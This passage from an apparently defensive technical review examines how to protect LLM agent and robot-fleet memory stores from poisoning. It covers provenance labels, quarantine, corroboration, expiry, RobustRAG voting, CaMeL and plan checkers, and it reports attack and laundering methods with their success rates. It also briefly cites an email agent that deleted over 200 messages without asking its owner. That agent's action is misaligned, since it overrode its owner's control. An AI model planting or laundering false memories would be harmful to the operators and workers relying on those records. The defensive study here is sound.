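| Record provenance | Shows which model wrote the entry, not that it is wrong | Limits what a stranger's text can authorise | Limits planted records if their source labels are right |
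| Keep the original | Allows a check of the caption | Shows the notice, which may look genuine | Fails if the attacker altered the scene or image |
| Quarantine | Helps only if a later check finds the error | Catches text with suspicious features | Catches records with suspicious features or sources |
| Seek corroboration | Helps if the sources make different mistakes | Fails if both sources read the same notice | Helps if the attacker can't reach both sources |
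| Set an expiry date | Ends the error unless the model repeats it | Ends the error unless the notice is still up | Ends the error unless the attacker or a backdoor renews it |
| Log and withdraw | Repairs the store after discovery | Repairs the store after discovery | Repairs the store, but not a poisoned model |

### Who sent the entry

A digital signature lets the fleet's server confirm that an entry came from a particular robot or account and that nobody changed it on the way. This stops an outsider from writing "aisle 7 is closed" directly to the store. But a signature doesn't show that the entry is true, because a robot will also sign an entry about a pallet it invented or a claim it copied from an attacker's false notice.

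Language models can miss this distinction. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) asked a software agent to choose between two code packages. One publisher's description falsely claimed that development of the rival package had stopped. The agent chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 72 trials, and in 69 of 72 when the description carried a valid signature. In 36 of those 72 replies, it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The attack still succeeded in all 72 trials when each description was labelled as its publisher's own statement. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% between models.

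One proposed safeguard checks whether a sender has standing, meaning the right to make claims about a given subject. A publisher may describe its own package but may not declare a rival's package dead, and software can enforce that rule without knowing whether the claim is true. The check stopped 130 of 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. An attacker who knew how the check worked found many wordings that got past it, but they changed only 1.7 percent of the agent's decisions.

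A warehouse could similarly let the floor manager's account close an aisle, and let a supplier's document describe only the supplier's goods. The rule would give less protection against false entries from robots, because their job is to report on aisles, so they are allowed to make the claim an attacker wants them to make.

### Where the claim came from

The security organisation OWASP already advises developers to label every memory write with its source, according to *Compaction Laundering* (2026). The label has to stay attached when an agent rewrites the content. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads a workflow on a web page and stores it as the user's own habit, in wording that no longer shows where it came from. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the memories, 93 percent of the attacks in one test set later caused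 an unauthorised action.

Their software, PPMF, keeps the source label in a field that the model can't edit. If sources o₁ to oₙ support a claim c, then

authority(c) ≤ min{authority(o₁), …, authority(oₙ)},

unless the platform has recorded the user's confirmation. A summary that combines a supervisor's remark with a stranger's notice therefore can't give the notice the supervisor's authority. PPMF let none of the tested attacks through, including some with fake confirmation markers in the text, and still allowed the actions that users had confirmed. *MAP-Graph* (2026) also calculates trust from all of an entry's recorded ancestors.

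Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested a stricter system, TMA-NM, on eight language models. TMA-NM labels each entry by the channel it arrived through. A summary of untrusted text stays untrusted, and the output of a trusted tool is also untrusted if the tool received untrusted text. An untrusted entry can lead to a payment, a settings change or another consequential action only if two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant detail or the user approves that exact action.

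Louck compared TMA-NM with versions of three other approaches. One resembles *MemLineage* (2026), which signs each entry, records which entries it came from and blocks sensitive actions that depend on outside material. Some attacks planted text directly. Others laundered it, hiding its origin by having the agent summarise it, passing it through a trusted tool or planting several copies that seemed to agree.

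| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Score the text for trustworthiness | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Follow links between entries | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Control data flow within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

TMA-NM's zero attack success rates result largely from the assumption that an attacker can't forge the channel label. In a separate test, an attacker who knew how the defence worked wrote fake confirmations into the text and never succeeded. But this was the weakest attack even on undefended agents, succeeding 22 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for blatant attacks. When Louck removed the labels from TMA-NM, all the attacks worked as well as they had with no defence.

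The check takes about a microsecond and needs no extra model call, so it would suit an onboard computer. Its main drawback is that every legitimate action based on unconfirmed outside information needs the user's approval, and a robot on a night shift may have nobody to ask. TMA-NM also doesn't stop untrusted entries from biasing answers, so an assistant could still tell a supervisor that aisle 7 is closed.

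Louck and Xu and colleagues tested software agents, which receive web pages and user messages through different channels. A robot sees both a real pallet and a stranger's notice through the same camera. If its software accepts everything from the camera, it will accept the notice too, but rejecting unconfirmed camera input would mean confirming every observation. The software could label words read from a surface as outside text and everything else as the robot's own observation, but the captioning model would have to keep the two apart.

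### The original words and images

Provenance records don't show whether a model has misunderstood a genuine source. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) examined this failure without an attacker. One model kept notes on who had permission to do what in simulated procurement, cybersecurity and finance tasks, and another acted on those notes. When the first model wrote structured notes from the whole history at once, the second carried out 0.8 percent of the unauthorised requests. When the first model updated its notes in stages, seeing only the old notes and the latest messages, the figure rose to 27.7 percent.

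Keeping the original history made it possible to rebuild the notes from it. Doing so at every third update reduced unauthorised actions to 4.3 percent, while the share of legitimate requests carried out rose from 94.5 to 96.0 percent. However, the model had to read up to three times as much text, and the improvement didn't last. In a small procurement test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5 percent when the rebuild came last and 48.1 percent when two ordinary updates followed it.

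Telling the model to record permissions only from authorised approvers was less reliable. It halved the average rate to 13.5 percent but almost doubled the rate in cybersecurity, from 10.5 to 20.4 percent. Cerruti and colleagues also cite a real loss of this kind from February 2026, when an email agent compressed its context, lost its owner's instruction to ask before acting and deleted more than 200 messages.

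Keeping the original remark or image helps only if the model uses it well. In Kwon's access tests, most models relied on a remark stored word for word as much as on a rewritten one. Images can add details that a caption omits, and Khoruzhaya and colleagues measured how much adding them helped LVMem. They kept the memory and the question-answering model fixed and changed only whether the model also received the images linked to the five retrieved captions. They then repeated the comparison with a newer captioning model and more detailed instructions.

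| Captions | Images shown | Yes/no questions answered correctly | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReMEmbR captions | 0 | 66.7% | 60.3 m |
| Original ReMEmbR captions | 5 | 77.3% | 71.7 m |
| Newer, more detailed captions | 0 | 76.1% | 43.6 m |
| Newer, more detailed captions | 5 | 78.0% | 54.6 m |

Adding the images to the original captions raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Better captions without images raised it nearly as much, and adding images to those helped only slightly. With 20 of the original captions instead of five, adding the images made no real difference.

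Images also made position estimates about 11 metres worse with both sets of captions. Khoruzhaya and colleagues suggest that the model relied on the images instead of the coordinates in the retrieved text. A robot might do better to check for the pallet in the image but take its position from the stored data. LVMem keeps a link to only one frame per clip, which may not show everything in the caption. The researchers did not test the images against an attacker.

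### Quarantine and links between memories

A quarantined entry stays in the store, but no robot can use it until a check releases it. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *MAPLE-Guard* on groups of software agents with private and shared memories. They use "memory link" for the connection formed when an agent writes, retrieves, shares or reuses an entry. A planted entry can pass along these links to an agent that never exchanged a message with the attacker.

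MAPLE-Guard checks an entry at each of these steps. It calculates a risk score from the entry's source, its history, suspicious phrases and the record of the agent that wrote it. It calculates the score with fixed rules and no extra model call. At the write step, it can accept the entry, add a warning, quarantine it or reject it.

In the main tests, three of eight agents were attackers. The table shows the results with Gemma, the weaker of the two models tested. "Damage" is the share of the other agents' final answers that used a planted memory and failed the task. The last two columns come from separate tests without an attack.

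| Benchmark | Damage without guard | Damage with guard | Tasks solved without guard or attack | Tasks solved with guard, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 75.1% | 5.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| LongMemEval (long user histories) | 67.8% | 0.7% | 34.2% | 32.8% |
| AppWorld (choosing actions in apps) | 68.8% | 0.0% | 75.1% | 80.4% |
| CSQA (commonsense questions) | 28.7% | 21.8% | 81.5% | 83.5% |
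| InjectAgent (using tools) | 84.4% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 46.8% |

Ordinary performance changed little, but protection varied widely. On InjectAgent, the filter PIGuard reduced damage to 32.3 percent, a better result than MAPLE-Guard's. In a separate test with 50 agents, MAPLE-Guard reduced damage only from 24.3 to 21.8 percent, which is discouraging for large fleets.

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the earlier checks add anything to a filter at retrieval. On AppWorld, a version that checked entries only at retrieval solved 65.0 percent of tasks under attack, with 21.6 percent damage. Checking at every step raised success to 88.4 percent and cut damage to 0.1 percent. On LongMemEval, the most important single check was the one before an entry moved from private to shared memory. Removing it raised damage from 0.9 to 14.5 percent. This suggests letting a robot use its own observations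 before the rest of its fleet can.

Much of the benefit depended on feedback that a warehouse wouldn't have. After each task, the benchmark checked the agents' result against the correct answer, and the guard adjusted its trust in the memories they had used according to whether they had succeeded. Without this feedback, success on AppWorld fell from 88.4 to 67.7 percent. A robot that detours around an aisle wrongly recorded as closed still delivers its load, so the guard might even come to trust the false entry more. In the main tests, the attackers also didn't know about the guard.

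A plain false statement could get past the first check. A rough calculation from the published weights gives "aisle 7 is closed" from an outside source a score below 0.3, while the total-score rule for quarantine starts at 0.5. The check before sharing is stricter and would quarantine the entry if the software had marked it as external, but it would also quarantine a true report of a closure from that source.

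### When a second source helps

Suppose two robots each have a probability p of wrongly reporting a pallet in a clear aisle. Let X₁ and X₂ equal 1 when the corresponding robot makes this error and 0 when it doesn't. The probability that both make it is the average of X₁X₂, which is the product of their averages plus their covariance. With a correlation r between the errors, the covariance is r · p(1 − p), so

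P(both wrong) = p² + r · p(1 − p).

If each robot errs 5 percent of the time and the errors are independent, both err 0.25 percent of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both err about 2.6 percent of the time (0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475). Once one robot has made the error, the other repeats it 52.5 percent of the time, so a second report only about halves the error rate.

Adding more robots may not help much either. One simple way to produce this correlation is for a fraction r of scenes, such as those with certain reflections, to affect every robot alike, while the robots err independently in the rest. The probability that all n robots are wrong is then

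r · p + (1 − r) · pⁿ,

which gives the earlier formula when n is 2 and never falls below r · p.

| Correlation r | Two robots both wrong | Ten robots all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 0.50% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Robots in a fleet often run the same vision model, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. *Safety in Embodied AI* warns that weaknesses in a shared vision model pass to every system built on it. None of the robot studies described so far measures the correlation r for a fleet, and the value of 0.5 is only an illustration. An operator could estimate r by sending several robots past the same scenes and counting how often they make the same mistake.

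A depth sensor, a ceiling camera that uses a different vision model, or a worker would probably make a better second source than another robot of the same type. Kwon's agents made no errors when they could check a memory against a reliable staff directory. Under TMA-NM's rule, repeated copies of a claim don't count as independent confirmation. A warehouse could similarly count all robots with the same vision model as one source.

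An attacker may fool even different models at the same time. If every robot reads the false notice in aisle 7, their reports all depend on the same piece of paper. The maintenance schedule would be a useful second source, provided that the attacker can't edit it and nobody updated it because of the notice.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits how long an entry can mislead the fleet, whatever made it false. If pallets leave the aisle at a constant rate after an average stay of T, the chance that a pallet seen at time 0 is still there at time t is e^(−t/T). To keep the entry only while this chance is at least c, the software should set

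t = T · ln(1/c).

With an average stay of two hours and c = 0.5, the entry expires after about 83 minutes. The aisle's status should then become "unknown", not "clear".

The store must then enforce the date. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement. None reliably enforced the change by default. Two systems could return both policies, and each ranked the old one higher in every scenario. Agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The old policy was a genuine record, so checking its signature or provenance would not have excluded it.

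One of the systems, mem0, withheld the old policy by default when the researchers wrote its expiry date into the record. When mem0 had to infer the change from ordinary text, it stored the new policy without retiring the old one. Setting the expiry date when the entry is written would therefore be safer for a robot than relying on a model to detect later that the pallet has gone.

### Withdrawing an entry and its descendants

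Suppose an operator learns on Thursday that Monday's notice about aisle 7 was false. By then, the software may have copied the closure into a shift summary and saved a detour as the usual route. If each entry records its parents, the software can follow the links and withdraw

{e} ∪ D(e),

where e is the false entry and D(e) is everything derived from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a repair method that withdraws all the derived entries first and then restores only those that pass a new check. A detour that also avoids a real obstacle could therefore return.

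Software can trace an entry to the summaries made from it only if the model recorded the sources of each summary. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* warns that poisoned content can reappear from summaries, search indexes and copies after a clean-up that seemed successful. A log that nobody can edit helps an investigator reconstruct the steps, but only those that the software logged.

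*memorywire* (2026) reports a test of recovery from 30 planted entries. The score combined how well a method removed false content, kept useful content and prevented the attack from returning, so doing nothing and wiping the store both scored zero. Filters for suspicious text scored only 0.036 out of 1. No automatic method that preserved the rest of the store could remove a false instruction embedded in an otherwise true entry. The software quarantined such entries for human review. *MemSecBench* (2026) likewise counts a repair as a failure if it also removes good information.

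Withdrawal also works for confabulation once someone has found the cause. If an update made a captioning model mistake reflections for pallets, the operator could withdraw every entry that version produced and caption the stored images again. Replacing the entries is much harder if the store holds only text.

### The risk of keeping out true warnings

Strict rules for admitting entries can leave robots unaware of real hazards. If each robot notices a real pallet 90 percent of the time and the fleet requires two independent reports, two passing robots will both report it only 81 percent of the time. Other robots may also head for the aisle while the entry waits for confirmation. Similarly, in Louck's software tests, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96 to 77 percent when TMA-NM had no way to accept outside information that trusted sources had confirmed.

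A fleet can avoid some of this drawback by letting unconfirmed entries justify caution but not risky acts. Similarly, in PPMF, information from an outside source remains available to the model but can't by itself authorise a purchase or deletion. For a robot, an unconfirmed "aisle 7 is blocked" could justify slowing down or taking a detour, but an unconfirmed "aisle 7 is clear" would not justify entering at full speed.

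The difference follows from the costs. Let q be the probability that the entry is true, H the cost of driving into a real blockage and D the smaller cost of a detour. Given a report that the aisle is blocked, a detour is worthwhile when

qH > D, or q > D / H.

If a collision is 100 times as bad as a detour, a 1 percent chance that the aisle is blocked is enough to justify a detour. After a report that the aisle is clear, the robot should drive in only if (1 − q)H < D, where q is the probability that the aisle is clear, H is the harm from a collision and D is the harm from a detour. The robot therefore needs to be more than 99 percent sure that the aisle is clear.

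But the same rule lets an attacker keep robots out of an open aisle with a warning that is only slightly believable. The fleet can limit the damage by giving unconfirmed warnings a short expiry time and sending one robot to check the aisle slowly, with its obstacle sensors on. The fleet could also use that robot's observations to correct a false entry.

Sometimes no cautious option is available. A drone with a nearly empty battery has to land somewhere, and an unconfirmed report of people on one roof may divert it to a worse roof.

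## Safeguards when an entry is retrieved and acted on

Some false entries will get past every check at the write step. Suppose a robot retrieves five entries, four of them true and one falsely listing aisle 7 as closed. Software can still limit the harm by changing how the model combines the entries, or by checking the resulting plan before the robot moves.

### Answering from each entry separately

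Most systems put all the retrieved entries in one context, where a single false entry can sway the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question from each entry separately and the software then combines the answers. A planted entry can corrupt only the answer that comes from it.

If the possible answers are fixed in advance, the software can count votes. For the question "Is aisle 7 open?", the four true entries give "open" and the false one gives "closed", so "open" wins by four votes to one. Suppose the entries the attacker did not plant give the leading answer a votes and the runner-up b votes, and the attacker controls m of the retrieved entries. The leading answer is certain to win if

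a − b > m,

because the attacker can add at most m votes to the runner-up. The table applies this rule to five retrieved entries. An entry with nothing relevant to the question casts no vote.

| Votes for "open" | Mistaken or outdated votes for "closed" | No vote | Planted entries | Is "open" certain to win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes, 4 > 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes, 2 > 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No, the vote can tie |
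| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | No, the vote can tie |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes, 3 > 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | No, "closed" can win |

The guarantee holds whatever the planted entries contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the method works. It fails when there are too many planted entries, or when too few of the other entries answer the question correctly. In the third row, one outdated entry is enough to remove the guarantee.

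Free-text answers are harder to count because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from these keywords alone. With n usable answers, a keyword must appear in at least

min(α · n, β)

of them. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. With ten answers, a keyword needs two appearances, so one planted entry can't introduce a new word by itself. With five answers it needs only one, and "closed" would reach the final step. A robot that retrieves five entries would need a stricter setting, such as α = 0.4.

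The researchers retrieved ten web passages for each question and assumed an attacker controlled one of them. They could prove the answer would stay correct for 69 to 71 percent of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 percent of short-answer questions. Actual attacks on the short-answer questions succeeded at most 15 percent of the time, down from 37 to 97 percent. Accuracy without an attack was usually close to that of an ordinary system. The guarantee disappeared when the attacker controlled five of the ten passages. Answering took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long on a data-centre processor.

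When a robot's model answers from each memory entry separately and a vote decides between the answers, the result can't take account of which entry is newer. If four entries from 08:15 report a pallet and one from 09:10 reports a clear aisle, the vote will favour the pallet, although a model that read all five together could work out that someone had moved it. Xiang and colleagues deliberately ignore timestamps because an attacker might forge them, but a fleet whose software sets the times itself could discard outdated entries before the vote.

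Correlated captioning errors can also win the vote without any attacker, since three entries that repeat one mistake will outvote two correct ones.

### What later tests found

Later studies found less protection than the original results suggest. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested RobustRAG against seven attacks designed to produce a particular false answer. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with five texts retrieved for each, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rates from 51–97 percent to 23–31 percent, but it answered correctly only 39–46 percent of the time. In several of these attacks, planted texts seem to have filled most of the five places, a case the method's guarantee does not cover.

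Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran a test closer to the five-entry example, with one planted passage among five. They adapted RobustRAG's keyword method and asked 100 questions from each of two datasets. On Natural Questions, the method reduced the number of responses containing the attacker's answer from 64 to 42. On HotpotQA, the number stayed at 60 because the method removed the attacker's answer from 15 responses and introduced it in 15 others.

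These counts include responses that mention the attacker's answer but reject it. Dahal and Xiong checked 20 apparent new failures under another defence by hand and found that only 6 were real. They also had a language model judge whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer. By that measure, the adapted method still reduced endorsements from 42 to 20 on Natural Questions, but it did not help on HotpotQA.

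HotpotQA questions usually require facts from two documents, which may explain the difference. Xiang and colleagues left such questions to future work, but robots face them too. For example, to find a route to the loading bay that avoids a blocked aisle, a model may need one entry about the blockage and another about the route.

TrustRAG, the defence that did best in both studies, filters suspicious passages and resolves conflicts partly by using what the model learned in training. It reduced endorsements from 35 to 11 on HotpotQA. That approach suits questions about capital cities, but training doesn't cover current local facts, such as whether aisle 7 is open this morning.

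When Dahal and Xiong simply told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, its endorsements of the attacker's answer rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

Attacks succeeded less often when there were more true entries. Zhang and colleagues enlarged their datasets with texts that gave the correct answer. On Natural Questions, one attack's success rate fell from 62 percent to 11 percent with a medium expansion and 3 percent with a large one. The success rate of another attack, designed to get the most from each planted text, fell from 88 percent to 50 percent and then 20 percent. A fleet may therefore be harder to mislead about an aisle it passes all day than about a storeroom it visits once a month, provided that the extra entries about the aisle are true and independent.

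### How models weigh an entry against what they believe

A model may already favour one answer before it reads an entry. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how new evidence changes that preference in more than ten million trials with 12 models. If q(y) is the probability the model gave answer y before reading evidence e, they describe its later probability as

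p(y | e) ∝ q(y)ʷ · exp(φₑ(y)),

where w is the weight the model gives to its earlier view, and φₑ is the push from the evidence towards the answer it proposes. Someone who updated by the rules of probability would have w = 1. On arithmetic problems, the models' weights were between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their own earlier view too little weight.

Suppose a model initially puts the odds that aisle 7 is open at 4 to 1, and a weak entry doubles the odds that it is closed. With w = 1, "open" is still twice as likely as "closed", and the robot keeps its route. With w = 0.4, the original odds of 4 shrink to 4⁰·⁴, or about 1.74. The same entry then makes "closed" more likely, at about 53 percent, and the robot changes its route.

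Models were also more easily persuaded by answers they already considered plausible, including mistakes they were prone to make. If one model both writes and reads a robot's entries, a mistake that seemed plausible when it wrote a caption will probably seem plausible again when it answers a question. This is an inference, because Kawada and Kellis tested reasoning problems, not camera captions.

Asking the model to check an entry before using it may not help. In one set of logic problems, models correctly rejected proposed answers when asked to judge them, then adopted 93 to 100 percent of those rejected answers when solving the problems. Similarly, in Kwon's access tests, a model noted that the evidence was weak but still granted access. It would be safer for the software to remove rejected entries before the answering model reads the rest, so that excluding them doesn't depend on the model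 following its own verdict.

### Keeping retrieved text from choosing actions

Another approach is to decide, before any model reads untrusted text, which steps a robot may take. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) does this for software agents with a system called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads documents and other untrusted text, but it can't use tools and only fills in values the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and blocks any step that breaks the operator's policy.

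Suppose a supervisor asks a robot to deliver a load through aisle 7, or through aisle 9 if aisle 7 is closed. The program would look up the aisle's status and choose between the two routes. If a stored notice contains an instruction to unlock the back door, the robot won't follow it, because the program has no step for unlocking doors and the second model can't add one.

This protection makes the system somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks for software agents, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. Some tasks are hard to plan in advance because the right next step depends on what a document contains.

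The guarantee covers which steps the program can take, but not whether the values are true. If the store falsely lists aisle 7 as closed, the second model correctly returns "closed", and the program sends the robot through aisle 9, as the supervisor allowed. Because CaMeL tracks the source of each value, an operator could write a policy that requires a second source before the robot changes route. The operator would then have to deal with the same problems of provenance and corroboration that arise when an entry is written.

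### Checking the plan

A separate program can also inspect the finished plan. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker from the Binghamton University group that built the MuTRAP backdoor. The checker first takes a description of the robot's surroundings and removes objects that the plan doesn't involve. A language model then judges each action in turn. If it accepts an action, another model call updates the description with the effects the action would have, and then the model judges the next action.

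The checker has to keep track of changes because steps that each look harmless can cause harm together. *AI Robots Fall Prey to Trigger Words* (gHale, 2026) gives the example of a robot that puts someone's medicine in a cardboard box and later puts the box in the bin. Throwing away a box is normally fine, so the checker has to remember that the medicine is inside.

Altaweel and colleagues tested PROTEA on household plans from a simulator, some of which they altered to include harmful actions such as pouring detergent into a coffee maker. They compared it with a simpler check in which the model read the whole plan at once. In the table, "caught" is the share of harmful plans the checker flagged, and "correct alarms" is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

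| Judge | Whole plan: caught | Whole plan: correct alarms | PROTEA: caught | PROTEA: correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these three models, checking step by step caught no more harmful plans in practice and produced many more false alarms. The judges flagged harmless steps that looked suspicious in isolation, such as switching on a second light. But PROTEA helped three other models, which had caught only 51 to 79 percent of harmful plans when they read the whole plan. An operator would therefore need to test the checker with the model the robot will use.

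False alarms would be a larger problem in service than in the test, because most plans in a working fleet are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that a checker catches 95 percent of harmful plans and wrongly refuses 10 percent of safe ones. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful, fewer than 1 percent of the checker's alarms will be correct. Supervisors who see that many false alarms may start to approve every plan.

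PROTEA also needs up to two model calls for each action, so a 20-step plan could take 40 calls. At half a second per call, that would add 20 seconds. Altaweel and colleagues report no timings.

Other guards use formal rules. Altaweel and colleagues describe RoboGuard as turning general safety rules into specific ones for the robot's surroundings and removing unsafe plans. Its developers, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), report in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* that RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans carried out under attack from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent, without reducing performance on safe plans. Altaweel and colleagues object that such guards need carefully written rules and expert knowledge, and that the rules often don't carry over to new settings.

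### Why the checker needs its own view of the world

PROTEA assumes that the checker has a trusted judge and an accurate description of the robot's current surroundings. A poisoned store can break the second assumption. Suppose a pallet blocks aisle 7, but a false entry lists the aisle as clear, and the robot plans to drive through at full speed. If the checker takes its description from the same store, it will check the plan against an empty aisle and approve it. In symbols, the robot acts on

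plan = P(S), if C(P(S), S) = safe,

where P is the planner, C the checker and S the store. A false entry in S affects both. Replacing the second S with live sensor readings z gives C(P(S), z), and the checker can now detect the pallet. A better judge or stricter rules would not have the same effect, because the plan really would be safe in the world that the store describes.

Zhang, Braunl and colleagues (2024), in *SafeEmbodAI*, built a check of this kind for a simulated mobile robot. A language model tells the robot how far to drive or turn. Before the robot drives straight for a distance d, software reads the distance l(θ) to the nearest object in each direction θ from a laser scanner. It allows the move only if

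l(θ) − |d| ≥ s

for every direction within a set angle of the robot's heading, where s is the required safety distance. Suppose the pallet is 3 metres ahead and s is 0.5 metres. The software would allow a 2-metre move, which leaves 1 metre, but refuse a 2.8-metre move, which leaves only 0.2. The rule uses neither the store nor the language model, so no entry can change its result. It also needs only a few subtractions, so it should add almost no delay.

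In a complex simulated environment under attack, the complete SafeEmbodAI system performed 267 percent better than the baseline on a measure of how well the robot explored while pursuing its task. That figure doesn't show how many unsafe moves the distance rule caught, because the system also added a security prompt and a record of earlier commands.

The rule treats every turn as safe, although a long robot can hit a rack while turning. It also uses the size of d but not its direction, so taken literally, it would check the space in front of a robot that is about to reverse. A laser scanner can also miss glass or an object above its beam.

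Fixed limits on speed and force help with hazards the sensors miss, because they reduce the harm from a collision even when the model is wrong. But the obstacle-avoidance command that BT6 found in the Unitree Go2 suggests that the model must not be able to change these limits. In the robot design they analysed, Nagaraja and colleagues found no independent check on the meaning of commands between the user's input and the motors. They don't recommend a particular guard, but their analysis treats the language model's output as untrusted advice.

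Neither live sensors nor fixed limits help much against a false "aisle 7 is closed", because the detour itself is safe.

### When to ask, stop or fall back

If the evidence is too weak, the system can decline to act on it. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer and A the cost of asking someone. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) · L > A.

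If a wrong route wastes four minutes and asking a question takes one, the robot should ask whenever its answer has more than a 25 percent chance of being wrong. That probability has to be a realistic estimate, and the model's stated confidence may not provide one.

Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that make a system decline to answer when its retrieval scores show an unusual pattern. The researchers set the threshold so that about 1 percent of clean questions would trigger a false alarm. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage among the five retrieved, two of the detectors stopped 59 of the 60 responses that contained the attacker's answer. When the attacker could plant five passages per question, they stopped none of 96 such responses. On Natural Questions, the same detectors stopped about half of these responses with one planted passage and 1 of 92 with five.

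The likely reason is that a single planted passage, written to match the question, scores well above the genuine ones. When planted passages fill all five places, their scores are similar and none stands out. The system therefore stopped abstaining when it had the least reliable evidence.

*GuardRAG* (2026) has roughly the opposite weakness. It groups similar documents and removes suspicious groups, so it may miss an attack that places only a few documents in the results. The paper also warns that genuine documents that agree closely can look like a coordinated attack. Five robots' accurate reports of the same pallet could be mistaken for one.

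Software could also use the vote margin in RobustRAG to decide whether a robot should act. It could assume that one of the five entries is false and let the robot act only when the leading answer is ahead by more than one vote. If the vote were closer, the software would ask a supervisor or send a robot to look at the aisle. This would catch disagreement between entries, but not an error repeated in all five.

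At night, when there may be nobody to ask, the robot could stop if it would not block a fire exit, or it could hand over to a simple controller. The controller might drive it slowly to a fixed waiting point, using live sensors and a map that engineers have checked. The controller should not read the language model's entries, and its map should have no write channel, or the false entry could affect the fallback as well.

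A robot that abstains too often is useless. *PRA-RAG* (2026) points out that a system can reduce attack success simply by refusing to answer, and therefore requires a minimum accuracy from any defence. For a fleet, the equivalent test would count completed deliveries as well as prevented errors.

An attacker may also want the system to abstain. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of poisoning attacks, one type of planted text made the system refuse to answer 85 percent of the targeted questions from Natural Questions. RobustRAG reduced this only to 53 percent, while a method that has the model reason about which passages to trust reduced it to 7 percent. If robots stopped whenever their entries conflicted, someone who planted a few contradictory reports about the main aisles could halt much of the fleet, even if no robot accepted a false report.
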